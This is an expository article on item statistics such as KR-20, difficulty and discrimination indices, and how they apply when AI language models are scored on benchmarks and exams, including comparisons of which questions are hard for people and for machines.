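The Kuder–Richardson formula for reliability, n/(n − 1) × (1 − Σpq/Var(X)), is called KR-20 because it was equation 20 in *The Theory of the Estimation of Test Reliability*. The variance of the total score, Var(X), is the sum of the item variances, Σpq, plus a part that comes from the covariances between items. These covariances are positive when people who pass one item also tend to pass another. If the items are unrelated, Var(X) equals Σpq and KR-20 is zero. Kuder and Richardson concluded that a test is reliable only to the extent that its items correlate positively with one another.

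The factor n/(n − 1) comes from imagining a second test in which every item has a twin. The covariance between the two total scores is the sum of n² covariances, one for each pairing of an item on one test with an item on the other. The real test gives the values for the n(n − 1) pairings of different items. The other n pair an item with its own twin and can't be observed. If each of these equals the average of the rest, the full sum is n²/(n(n − 1)), or n/(n − 1), times the sum of the observed covariances.

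Testers at the time usually split a test into two halves and correlated the scores. Kuder and Richardson objected that the result depends on the split, and a 20-item test can be split in half in 92,378 ways. KR-20 gives a single value, which underestimates reliability if its assumptions do not hold. Their equation 21 also assumes that all items are equally difficult, so it needs only the number of items and the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and took about two minutes to calculate. Brennan and Lee (2022) note that it never gives a higher value than KR-20. Many researchers now report Cronbach's alpha, which equals KR-20 when items are scored only as right or wrong.

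D has a direct connection with all this. Add up the D values of all the items, and the result is the difference between the mean total scores of the top and bottom groups. In a normal distribution that difference is 2.45 standard deviations, and 2.45 squared is about 6, so

Var(X) ≈ (ΣD)²/6

Gordon credits Ebel with showing in 1967 that the D values alone give a close approximation to the variance of a test. Putting this variance into KR-20 shows how much the average D matters. For 40 items that all have a p of 0.6, the figures are:

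| Average D | Variance of total scores | KR-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10.7 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 24.0 | 0.62 |
| 0.40 | 42.7 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 66.7 | 0.88 |

A test full of items that barely reach 0.2 would be nearly useless for ranking people. A few such items do little harm among better ones, especially if they cover something the others leave out.

### What the total score cannot show

D measures an item against the total score, which is made up of the same test's items. Suppose a geography test has 36 items on capital cities and 4 on reading maps. The top group will consist mainly of pupils who know their capitals. If they are no better than the others at reading maps, the four map items will have low D values. Removing those items will probably raise the test's reliability, but the test will then cover only capital cities.

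Richardson wrote in 1936 that an item's correlation with the total score "merely tells whether or not an item is in step with other items". Items selected by this correlation are more valid than the rejected ones only in that sense, and they are not necessarily the best items for predicting anything outside the test.

Gordon describes two studies with results like those in the geography example. In 1964 Richard Cox selected items from a pool by discrimination alone, and the resulting test did not represent the different educational objectives equally. Ten years later, Kwansa found that the same method left out some mathematical skills and greatly overrepresented others. Very high discrimination values can also be a bad sign. Linacre warns that an item that agrees almost perfectly with the others may only repeat what they already measure. For example, a test made of forty copies of one question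 would have a KR-20 of 1, and every copy would have an excellent D value.

If all the items on a test share a bias, the total score contains it too. The Force Concept Inventory is a 30-item physics test that universities have used for decades. Traxler and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 2,800 students in which no item had a D below 0.2. In their own samples, they compared men and women with similar total scores and used item response theory as a second check. They found six items that were substantially unfair to women and two that were substantially unfair to men. Removing all the significantly unfair items halved the gap between men's and women's scores in the main sample. The comparison still relies partly on the total score to decide which men and women are equally able.

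A criterion from outside the test avoids this circularity. In 1962, Ebel and colleagues proposed comparing experts with novices. Nearly all the experts should get a sound item right, and most novices should get it wrong. Gordon tried this with 240 true-false and 60 multiple-choice items on educational measurement, using specialists in the subject as the experts, and selected the best half of each set once by D and once by the expert–novice index. The two selections overlapped more than chance would explain for the true-false items, but not for the multiple-choice items. Even so, the two multiple-choice tests did not differ significantly in reliability, so a tester looking only at KR-20 would have had no grounds for choosing between them.

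## Can the two indices be used to score a single machine?

The difficulty index (p) and discrimination index (D) describe items, and each is computed from an item's column in a response matrix. A machine that takes a test once adds only one row, which can be scored. If that is the only row, p is 1 for each item the machine got right and 0 for each item it got wrong, and D is undefined because there are no upper and lower groups to compare.

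In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) apply item statistics to game-playing programs and call such indicators "populational", meaning that their values may change if the set of systems or problems changes. Anyone who uses p or D in scoring a single machine has to take the values from a reference group of people or other machines.

### Running one machine many times

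Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same item differently the next time. If a script asks an item 20 times in fresh conversations and the model is right 14 times, the model's success rate on that item is 0.7. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) builds scores from the expected results of repeated trials like these.

A p of 0.7 differs from a single machine's success rate of 0.7. In a group of ten people, it may mean that seven know the answer and three don't, and that all ten would answer the same way tomorrow. A machine with a success rate of 0.7 is a single examinee that answers the same item inconsistently.

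Treating the 20 runs as 20 examinees does not produce a useful D either. All runs of one machine have the same true score, so their totals differ only by luck, and those differences have zero reliability. A run's luck on the other items does not predict its result on a given item, so D should be close to zero for every item, apart from the inflation from counting the item in its own total.

Some published figures fall between the two quantities. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* reports a "machine facility" for each question in Spain's entrance exams for specialist health training, which is the share of 12 configurations that answered the question correctly. But the 12 configurations come from only four models, run at different settings and with two prompts.

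Repeated runs are still useful because they average out luck, which testers can't do as well with people, who remember the questions. In *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), a test of programs that write and improve computer games, one model's scores varied by 0.13 points over three rounds and another's by 36 points. A single run would have been a very unreliable measure of the second model. However, more runs of the same five items give no information about how a machine would do on other items.

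### Weighting the items

One way to borrow the indices is to make some items count more than others. If x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and w is the item's weight, the score is

weighted score = Σwx/Σw

In this invented example, p and D come from a group of people, and two machines then answer the same five items:

| Item | p | D | 1 − p | Machine X | Machine Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
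| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

Both machines score 60 per cent without weights. Weighting each item by 1 − p gives X 0.7/2.1, or 33 per cent, and Y 1.8/2.1, or 86 per cent. Weighting each item by D gives X 67 per cent and Y 70 per cent.

Weighting items by 1 − p assumes that an item deserves credit in proportion to the share of the group that failed it, whatever the reason for the failures. Item 5 carries 38 per cent of the total weight, but it may well be faulty, because fewer people passed it than would have by guessing among four options, and strong candidates did hardly better on it than weak ones.

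Weighting by D assumes that whatever separates strong from weak members of the group is also what matters in a machine. It gives item 5 very little influence, but without that item Y loses its small lead and the two machines tie at 69 per cent.

Weighting items by D can also favour some items because of who tried them out. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) uses Cambridge reading questions for learners of English and measures discrimination as a correlation. Suppose discrimination averaged 0.40 for questions tried out on intermediate learners and 0.24 for questions tried out on advanced learners, only because the advanced learners differed less from one another. If the questions were pooled into one test and weighted by these values, a typical intermediate question would count 1.7 times as much as a typical advanced one.

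### Proposals to score machines this way

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, calculate difficulty from the machines' own results. A question's difficulty score rises when competent models fail it, and a model's competence score rises when it solves difficult questions. The calculation repeats until both sets of scores settle. They applied it to 30 models and 35,550 questions, and the resulting ranking agreed with ranking by plain accuracy on about 92 per cent of pairs of models.

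Some of the disagreements are hard to accept. Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model with 20 per cent accuracy, ranks above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which has 30 per cent, because it solved 5.5 per cent of the hard questions and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite solved 2.4 per cent. Well over half of all the questions are multiple-choice, so some of these rare successes are probably guesses. The procedure also divides a question's credit among the models that solved it, so one lucky guess can give a model all of it. Zhang and colleagues report 90 per cent agreement with human judgments, against 50 to 63 per cent for four other methods, but those judgments were about which questions are difficult, not which models are better.

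One of the three parts of *GameXpert-Bench*, which is not a multiple-choice test, uses 604 pass-or-fail criteria and weights each by p(1 − p)². This weight is largest at p = 1/3 and zero when every model or no model meets the criterion. In the five-item example, it would give X 33 per cent and Y 90 per cent. The 15 models' scores run from 36 to 94. The paper takes this range as a sign that the weighting separates the models well, but the range alone can't show that, because unweighted scores might be spread just as widely.

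Here the 15 models being scored are also the reference group. If a new model joined and was the first to meet some criterion, that criterion's p would rise above zero and the criterion would start to count. Every other model's score would then fall, even though its games had not changed.

*Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* (2024) correlates children's p and D, separately, with a model's right and wrong answers across the problems, rather than using them as weights. In the five-item example, the correlation with p is 0.89 for X and −0.86 for Y. These values describe how the machines differ, but not how many items each got right.

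The paper also proposes using the correlation with D to tell whether a model is a good or a bad learner, but the correlation is not reliable enough for that. It is undefined for a machine that solves every problem, because the machine gets the same score on each one. If the machine fails a single problem, the correlation is negative when that problem has a high D and positive when it has a low one.

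### More noise and more weight for mistakes

Weighting the items does not remove the reward for guessing. A machine that picks at random among four options earns, on average, a quarter of each item's weight, and therefore 25 per cent of the total, whatever the weights are.

They do make its score less steady. Suppose a machine has the same chance s of getting each of n items right, independently of the others. The variance of its plain accuracy is s(1 − s)/n, and the variance of its weighted score is s(1 − s)Σw²/(Σw)². The weighted score is therefore as noisy as plain accuracy on a shorter test, whose length is

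effective number of items = (Σw)²/Σw²

For the five items with weights of 1 − p, this is 4.41/1.21, or 3.6. Weights of D also give 3.6. Weighting raises the standard deviation of a guesser's score from 19 percentage points to 23. On a benchmark of 1,000 items with the same mix of weights, it would reduce precision as much as removing 271 items.

Childs, Elgie and colleagues (2004), in *IRT-Linked Standard Errors of Weighted Composites*, found a milder version of this on a mathematics test for 14- and 15-year-olds in Ontario. They weighted whole question types rather than single items. Moving the weights further from the test's own design increased the standard errors by 5 to 10 per cent.

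Weighting can also make scores more consistent if it corrects for differences between sets of questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark for false statements by language models, weights questions by their estimated difficulty. Over ten runs of each of 25 models, weighting changed the average score only from 45.30 to 45.25 per cent, and scores varied less from run to run. According to the paper, without weighting some runs would benefit from questions about better-known subjects.

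Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem. In the previous section's biology test, the key gave influenza as the illness that antibiotics can cure. With p estimated from the top and bottom groups, that item would have a 1 − p weight of 0.59, compared with 0.33 for the sound item on photosynthesis and 0.06 for the one about the heart. A machine that knew the right answer would lose the most on the faulty item. With D weights the item would count −0.22, so a machine would lose marks for agreeing with the key. That is less unfair, but the proper remedy is to correct the key.

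HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most likely continuation of a short scene, contains an item about a man playing an accordion in the street. More than one ending is plausible. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) gives the item a difficulty value of 0.086 and a discrimination of −0.551. Weighting items by 1 − p would give this one a weight of 0.91, close to the maximum.

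### Bands and percentiles

An evaluator can use the indices without deciding how much a hard item is worth, by sorting the items into bands by p or D and reporting the machine's accuracy in each band. For the five items, X gets 2 out of 2 right where p is at least 0.8 and 1 out of 3 on the rest, while Y gets 0 out of 2 and 3 out of 3. The bands show that X missed only harder items and Y missed only easier ones, although both scored 60 per cent.

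The difficulty bands often contain too few questions to support much interpretation. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Peruvian National Licensing Medical Examination* (Flores-Cohaila, García-Vicente and colleagues, 2023) sorted 180 questions by difficulty using the answers of 1,025 examinees, and only two counted as hard. *Appraisal of ChatGPT's Aptitude for Medical Education* (Cherif, Moussa and colleagues, 2024) used 45 questions from a Tunisian exam on lung medicine, of which 12 were hard. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 21 per cent on those 12 in one conversation and 17 per cent in another, a difference of half a mark.

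Percentile placement reports the share of human candidates whose totals were lower than the machine's. It doesn't use p or D, but it depends on a reference group in the same way. X and Y would get the same percentile because their totals are equal.

A small difference in marks can make a large difference in percentile. Cherif and colleagues gave ChatGPT some background about the exam in the second conversation, and its total rose from 21 marks to 23 out of 45. Those two marks moved it from ahead of 91 students to ahead of 139, or from the 41st percentile to the 62nd. (These percentiles fit a group of 224 students, although the study describes 244.) But once a machine has beaten every candidate, further improvement cannot raise its percentile.

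A machine's percentile depends as much on who the candidates are as on the machine's answers. The 1,025 people in the Peruvian study were taking the exam as practice in a preparation course, and a machine would presumably beat fewer of them after they had finished revising. Flores-Cohaila and colleagues seem to have swapped two results. They write that 7.7 per cent of examinees beat GPT-3.5 and 22.5 per cent beat GPT-4, although GPT-4 had the higher score. *M3Kang* (2026) ranks models against the participants in a 2024 mathematics contest in Catalonia, using data on more than 68,000 people aged 10 to 18. With such a range of ages, a percentile is hard to interpret without knowing which year group it refers to.

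### What testers learned about weights

Designers of tests for people tried weighting items for decades and mostly gave it up. Benton (2018), in *Exploring the relationship between optimal methods of item scoring and selection*, quotes a 1970 review in which Wang and Stanley noted that many studies had shown "that item weighting is futile". Benton then tested weighting on 515 Cambridge exams, each with at least 5,000 candidates. Several kinds of weighting raised the estimated reliability by about 0.01. Unweighted scores typically had a correlation of 0.816 with the same candidates' results in other exams, and giving more weight to items that correlate well with the total raised this by 0.0013. Even weights chosen to predict those other results added only 0.012.

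Part of the reason is that an item with very high discrimination may only repeat what the other items measure, which is the reason Linacre gave for distrusting such items. Benton found almost no relationship between the items' item-rest correlations and the weights that predicted best.

The other part is arithmetic, since weights make less difference as the number of items grows. Suppose that all items have the same variance and that every pair correlates at 0.15. With the 1 − p weights from the example, a group's weighted and plain scores would correlate at 0.91 on five items and at 0.99 on 100 items with the same mix of weights. Childs and colleagues cite Wang and Stanley's conclusion that weights matter most when the parts being weighted are few and fairly independent of one another.

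Ganzfried and Yusuf (2018), in *Optimal Weighting for Exam Composition*, used machine learning to choose weights for a university exam and report a significant reduction in error. They measured error against the students' overall grades in the class, so the weights are fitted to those grades and would need a new justification for any other purpose, such as scoring a machine.

The reassuring results may not carry over to machines. They depend on items that correlate positively, which means that people who pass the hard items usually pass the easy ones too, so a candidate like Y would be rare. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo likewise call a system that does well on hard items and badly on easy ones "a strange specimen". If a machine behaves like that, its weighted and plain scores can differ widely even on a long test.

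### Is plain accuracy good enough?

The main argument against plain accuracy is that it depends on the mix of items. Adding 200 easy questions to a benchmark raises nearly every model's score and shrinks the differences between strong models. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the mix can even reverse a ranking. *Position* (2023), a paper on what AI evaluation can learn from human testing, objects that benchmarks treat all items as equally important even though some contain errors. Equal weighting is also a choice, and Childs and colleagues cite Gulliksen's observation that nobody can combine items without weighting them in some way.

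Plain accuracy has practical advantages, though. It needs no reference group, it stays the same when other models improve, and anyone with the row of answers can check it. It also has a mathematical defence. In *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) explain that under many item response theory models, examinees with higher plain totals tend to have higher ability. A reply, *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, accepts that this may justify ranking people but doubts that a ranking is always enough, such as when researchers want to measure change over time.

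For a single machine, plain accuracy broken down by difficulty is usually the better report. Readers who care more about hard items can look at the accuracy on those, and a faulty item counts no more toward the total than any other. Weights make the most sense when they are based on the intended use. Hernández-Orallo's average, for example, weights each task by its probability. A clinic choosing a model to answer patients' questions could weight each item by how often patients ask about it, and many of the most heavily weighted items would probably be easy.

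## Are questions that are hard for people also hard for machines?

Sorting a machine's answers by human p is more informative if machines tend to fail the same items as people. Researchers have tested whether they do in two ways. For a single machine, they compare its accuracy on items with high and low human p. For a group of machines, they calculate a second p, the share of machines that answer each item correctly, and correlate it with the human values. Most use Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the items have the same order of difficulty for people and machines, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

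### Early results with ChatGPT

The first studies tested ChatGPT on medical exams in 2023 and 2024. On the Peruvian licensing exam, the 1,025 people whom Flores-Cohaila and colleagues used as a reference group averaged 55 per cent, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of the models behind ChatGPT, scored 77 and 86 per cent. Cherif and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 on Tunisian questions about lung medicine, with and without background about the exam. Only 16 of their 45 questions were multiple-choice, and the rest asked for short written answers. With cut-offs at or near 0.3 and 0.7 for p, the machines' accuracy was:

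| Study and model | Hard items | Middle items | Easy items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flores-Cohaila and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 0% (of 2) | 64% (of 86) | 91% (of 92) |
| Flores-Cohaila and colleagues, GPT-4 | 0% (of 2) | 74% (of 86) | 99% (of 92) |
| Cherif and colleagues, without background | 21% (of 12) | 54% (of 25) | 62.5% (of 8) |
| Cherif and colleagues, with background | 17% (of 12) | 62% (of 25) | 68% (of 8) |

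Accuracy falls with difficulty in every row. GPT-4 missed 25 questions on the Peruvian exam, and only one of them was easy. After adjusting for subject and other question features, Flores-Cohaila and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's odds of a mistake were 33 times as high on moderate and hard questions as on easy ones. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 4 to 257, because GPT-4 missed only one easy question.

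Siebielec, Ordak and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment Study of ChatGPT-3.5's Performance on the Final Polish Medical Examination*, tested the model on 980 questions from five sittings of the exam that Polish medical students take to qualify. ChatGPT-3.5 correctly answered 37.1 per cent of the questions with a p of 0.5 or lower and 63.9 per cent of those with a higher p. The exam board calculates p from only the top and bottom 27 per cent of candidates, so some questions near 0.5 might have fallen in the other group if it had counted everyone.

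Human D predicted the models' scores less consistently. On the Peruvian exam, both models did slightly better on items with a D below 0.25 than on the others (81 against 76 per cent for GPT-3.5, and 88 against 85 for GPT-4). In Tunisia, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 31 and 38 per cent on items with a D below 0.3, but about 60 per cent on the rest. Difficulty may explain the Tunisian result, since an item that very few people pass cannot have a high D, and ChatGPT did badly on hard items.

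Far stronger models have since replaced these. They make so few mistakes on exams of this kind that it is harder to tell whether those mistakes tend to be on the questions that people find hard.

### Four Spanish exams

Spain uses four multiple-choice exams to rank candidates for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, tested 12 configurations of AI models on the January 2026 exams. The configurations combined six model setups (OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, and Anthropic's Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5) with two prompts, one neutral and one expert. Each configuration took the exams once. Of the 839 valid items, 828 had both human results and a usable answer from all 12 configurations.

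The exams deduct marks for wrong answers, so many candidates leave some questions blank. The researchers excluded the blanks when they calculated human p, because the machines always answer. Including the blanks made almost no difference to the correlation on the three exams where they could check.

The average p was 0.63 for people and 0.93 for machines, and the two sets of values correlated at 0.40 (95 per cent interval 0.34 to 0.45). The correlation was lowest in medicine (0.30) and highest in psychology (0.49). Machine p averaged 0.72 on the tenth of items that people found hardest and 1.00 on the tenth they found easiest.

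All 12 configurations answered 668 of the 828 items correctly. Some but not all were right on 150, and none was right on the other 10. On 147 items, fewer than half of the people were right but every configuration was. No item was answered correctly by at least 80 per cent of people but by fewer than half of the configurations.

The researchers also looked at items on which the most popular human answer was wrong. By coincidence there were 147 of these too, but only 77 items belong to both sets. People got 24 per cent of these items right. The machines did worse on them than on the other items, getting 80 per cent right compared with 96 per cent. When the machines made a mistake, they chose people's most common wrong answer 64 per cent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers in the same proportions as people, the figure would have been 65 per cent.

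With the 12 configurations treated as a class of examinees, KR-20 was 0.86 for medicine, 0.88 for pharmacy, 0.93 for psychology and 0.95 for nursing. The average correlation between an item and the total score ranged from 0.34 in psychology to 0.57 in medicine. These would be good values for a class of students. On the medical exam, however, the high KR-20 mostly reflects the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and the others. The variance of the total scores was 51, but it would have been 6 without Haiku's two configurations. The high KR-20 therefore gives little reason to trust the exam to rank the stronger models.

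### Are machines just abler candidates?

A ceiling effect could be lowering the correlation of 0.40, because 668 items have a machine p of 1 and the machines' results can't rank those items by difficulty. The researchers therefore simulated what would happen if the same things were hard for machines as for people, but machines were better at all of them.

The simulation first turns each item's human p into odds. An item that half the people pass has odds of 1 to 1, and one that 20 per cent pass has odds of 1 to 4. The simulation then multiplies the odds on every item by the same factor, which represents the machines' greater ability and is set so that the average simulated p matches the real mach­ines' average. It converts the new odds into a chance of success on each item, uses those chances to generate a panel's results, and correlates the panel's p with the human p. The researchers repeated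 this 2,000 times.

With an invented factor of 15, and machines that succeed or fail independently of one another, the arithmetic for three items is:

| Human p | Human odds | Machine odds | Chance that one machine is right | Chance that all 12 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 79% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 15 | 94% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 135 | 99% | 92% |

Even with a ceiling, hard items should therefore be much less likely than easy ones to get a perfect score from the panel. The average correlation in the simulation was 0.63, and 95 per cent of the runs fell between 0.59 and 0.66. None was as low as 0.40. The simulation also predicted 51 items that most people fail and every configuration passes, about a third of the actual number. But it reproduced the lack of items that are easy for people and hard for machines, so that lack is not evidence that people and machines differ.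 The conclusions stayed the same when the researchers allowed for guessing or varied the size of the machines' advantage.

This rules out one simple explanation, that the machines have the same advantage on every item and the ceiling hides the agreement. Some other explanations with a single scale of ability remain possible. Suppose that 40 per cent of candidates pass each of two items, but nearly all of the very best candidates pass the first and only half of them pass the second. A machine as able as those candidates would nearly always pass the first and often fail the second, although human p is the same for both. Human D might have shown how common such differences are, but the researchers could not calculate it because they had only the totals for each option.

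Another problem is that the 12 configurations come from only four models. If a machine has a 94 per cent chance of passing an item, 12 independent machines will all pass it 46 per cent of the time. If configurations of the same model always gave the same answer, the chance that all 12 pass would rise to 77 per cent, because only four results would be independent. Near-duplicates can therefore increase the number of items that people fail and every configuration passes, and lower the correlation, even if people and machines share one scale. Smaller panels gave correlations between 0.31 and 0.40, but the simulated value of 0.63 applies only to the full panel.

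Each configuration took the exams only once, so nobody knows how many of its mistakes it would repeat. Some questions may also have resembled older ones in the models' training data, which would make those questions easier for machines regardless of how hard they are for people.

### Do other exams give the same answer?

Models from five companies gave a similar result in Poland. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination*, Wojtas, Pak and Górski (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1 on two 120-question exams in anaesthesiology and intensive care. Human and machine p correlated at 0.36 on one exam and 0.35 on the other. These models were less closely related than the Spanish panel and made more mistakes, getting 84 per cent of answers right overall. With only five models, though, machine p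 can take just six values, so it is a crude measure.

The correlation can be much lower. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared item difficulty for people with item difficulty for 21 models, some of them old and weak. The correlation was only 0.13 on 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each of which at least 300 medical students had tried. Of the third of these questions that students found hardest, 70 per cent were solved by more than 90 per cent of the models, only slightly below the 76 per cent for the whole exam. On mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, the correlation was 0.39.

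Recording the probability that a language model assigns to the right option can reduce the ceiling problem, because two items that it gets right can still have different values, such as 0.99 and 0.60. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, correlated these probabilities with human p for 18 open models. On Cambridge reading questions for intermediate learners of English, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. On American school tests in reading, history and economics, they were generally weaker and varied a lot between year groups. Larger models did not show stronger correlations than smaller ones, so the correlation seems to depend more on the test than on the size of the model.

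In *Assessing the Efficacy of Ortho GPT*, Pohlmann, Glienke and colleagues (2025) found almost no relationship between which questions were hard for students and which were hard for models. They gave 207 questions from German orthopaedics exams to six models, including one specialized in orthopaedics, and correlated each model's right and wrong answers with p from about 180 students per question. All the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04. A single model's correlation can be stronger. If the Peruvian items are split at a p of 0.7, the correlation is 0.34 for GPT-3.5 and 0.38 for GPT-4.

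The orthopaedics data also show signs of error. The study lists ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4o as separate models, but the results for "ChatGPT" and "ChatGPT 4o" are identical, as if someone had entered the same answers twice. The reported difference between the specialized model and DeepSeek-R1 is so statistically significant that R1 must have failed more than 110 questions that the specialized model got right. That would put R1 below 50 per cent, although it scored 83 per cent on the Polish anaesthesiology exams. If the researchers recorded many answers wrongly, the errors could have hidden a real correlation. The lack of correlation in this study is weak evidence against the moderate correlations found in Spain and Poland.

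### Comparing people and chatbots with equal scores

A difference in p between people and machines can reflect both a gap in overall ability and an unusual strength or weakness on that item. Test makers separate the two by checking for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when examinees of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. The comparison of men and women with similar scores on the Force Concept Inventory was one such check. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) notes that DIF analysis requires data from hundreds or thousands of examinees in each group, and that a flagged item is not always unfair, because the groups may differ in a skill the test is meant to cover.

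Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) applied the method to people and chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They used a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken, and the 40 quantitative items of a university entrance exam with over 4,800 candidates. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each test 20 times.

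For each item, Zeinfeld and colleagues measured examinees' ability by their scores on all the other items, then fitted a curve for the chance of a right answer at each level of ability. They then added a term for whether the examinee was a chatbot, and another that let the gap between chatbots and people change with ability. They flagged the item if these terms improved the fit enough.

They flagged 10 items on each test. On the chemistry test, chatbots did better than students of equal ability on four items and worse on six. These are some of the flagged items:

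| Chemistry item | Students right | Chatbots right |
|---|---|---|
| Whether mass changes in an experiment | 48% | 98% |
| Concentration of a solution over several steps | 43% | 92% |
| A simplified diagram of particles in a solution | 92% | 48% |
| Working out a mass from the volume of a gas | 83% | 46% |

Unlike the Spanish exams, this test had items that were easy for people and hard for machines, such as the ones about the diagram and the gas. Across all 22 items, the ordinary correlation between the students' and the chatbots' p was −0.07. Because this test had so few items, the correlation on a longer test of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4.

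Two chemistry experts examined the flagged items. They thought the chatbots did well where a fixed rule gives the answer, even when students often share a misconception, and badly on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. The experts knew which group each item favoured and did not examine unflagged items for comparison, so their explanation is a reasonable but untested guess. The Spanish exams offer some support for the idea that images are harder for machines. When the medical exam's images were included, the machines got 90 per cent of the image questions right, compared with 97 per cent of the others.

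To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of human examinees 50 times. The method never flagged an item on the entrance exam, but it repeatedly flagged three on the chemistry test, all with item-rest correlations of 0.11 or less. One of these three was among the six items on which the chatbots had seemed to do worse. The researchers therefore recommend using the method only on items with an item-rest correlation of at least 0.2.

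This check does not account for the repeated runs. The 120 chatbot results come from six chatbots with 20 runs each, and runs of the same chatbot tend to repeat its particular mistakes. The random groups consisted of separate people, so they could not show how much this repetition exaggerates the evidence. The method also compares chatbots with students who have the same score, so chatbots that do better on some items must do worse on others. It is therefore good for finding a machine's relative strengths and weaknesses, but it cannot show whether people or machines are better at chemistry.

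### Predicting a machine's mistakes

Human p roughly predicts how often machines will fail a set of items. On the Polish anaesthesiology exams, Wojtas and colleagues found that the five models were wrong 34 per cent of the time on items that fewer than half of the doctors answered correctly, and 13 per cent of the time on the rest. An evaluator could therefore expect more mistakes on an exam of the same type that people find harder.

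An item's difficulty for doctors is much less useful for finding the models' mistakes. Only 41 of the 240 Polish items were answered correctly by fewer than half of the doctors, so checking those items alone would have missed 125 of the models' 194 mistakes, or 64 per cent.

Knowing which options people chose can help more than knowing p alone. On the Spanish exams, the trap items made up 18 per cent of the items but about 54 per cent of the machines' mistakes, though four out of five of the machines' answers to those items were still correct. An item can have a low p because few candidates have read about a rare disease, but a model trained on medical texts may know the answer. If an item is hard because it has a tempting wrong option, the model may choose that option too.

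The forecast may also become less useful as models improve. *The Shared Word* (2026) compares language models with people on 200 Dutch word puzzles, each with three human answers. Aya Expanse 32B, a fairly small model, solved 47 per cent of the puzzles for which all three human answers were correct and 18 per cent of those for which none was. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 per cent of the puzzles with no correct human answer. But three answers per puzzle is very few. If 30 per cent of people can solve a puzzle, three people will all fail it about a third of the time, so some of these puzzles may not have been especially hard.

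A high human p doesn't guarantee that a machine will succeed either, as the chemistry diagram shows. A teacher who wants questions that a particular chatbot will get wrong can't choose them by p alone and would have to try each one on the chatbot several times.

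## What do the indices mean when AI models are the examinees?

In the comparisons between people and machines, each item had a second p, the share of machines that got it right. Evaluators can calculate every item statistic for machines by using models as the rows of the response matrix. If 54 of 72 models answer an item correctly, p is 0.75. D compares how often the best-scoring and worst-scoring models answer the item correctly, and the item-rest correlation shows whether models that do well on the other items also tend to get this one right.

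The arithmetic is the same for AI models as for a class of pupils. A teacher mostly uses the results to judge whether an item will suit next year's class, while someone who runs a benchmark uses them to find out which items still distinguish between models and which only use up computing time.

### Two benchmarks in the OpenEval archive

Most developers publish a model's total score and discard the row of 1s and 0s it was computed from. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues against this practice. Its researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 items, to show that releasing item-level data is feasible. Each dataset covers between 11 and 252 models.

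The researchers analysed two response matrices from the archive. In the first, 66 models from before November 2023 answered 567 items from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions on academic subjects. In the second, 72 models from after June 2024 answered 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a successor that its designers meant to be harder and cleaner, with more wrong options and a review by experts. The researchers' graph reverses the difficulty scale, so that harder items have higher values, but this table uses p itself:

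| p | MMLU items | Mean item-rest correlation | MMLU-Pro items | Mean item-rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 or above | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

The table leaves out 22 MMLU-Pro items on which all the models had the same result, because such items have no item-rest correlation.

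More than a third of the MMLU-Pro items were already easy for the newer models, with a p of at least 0.8. A quarter of the MMLU items had a p below 0.2, although blind guessing among four options would give 0.25. The older models must have favoured the same wrong options on these items, or failed to give a usable answer. Success on these items was almost unrelated to success on the rest of the test.

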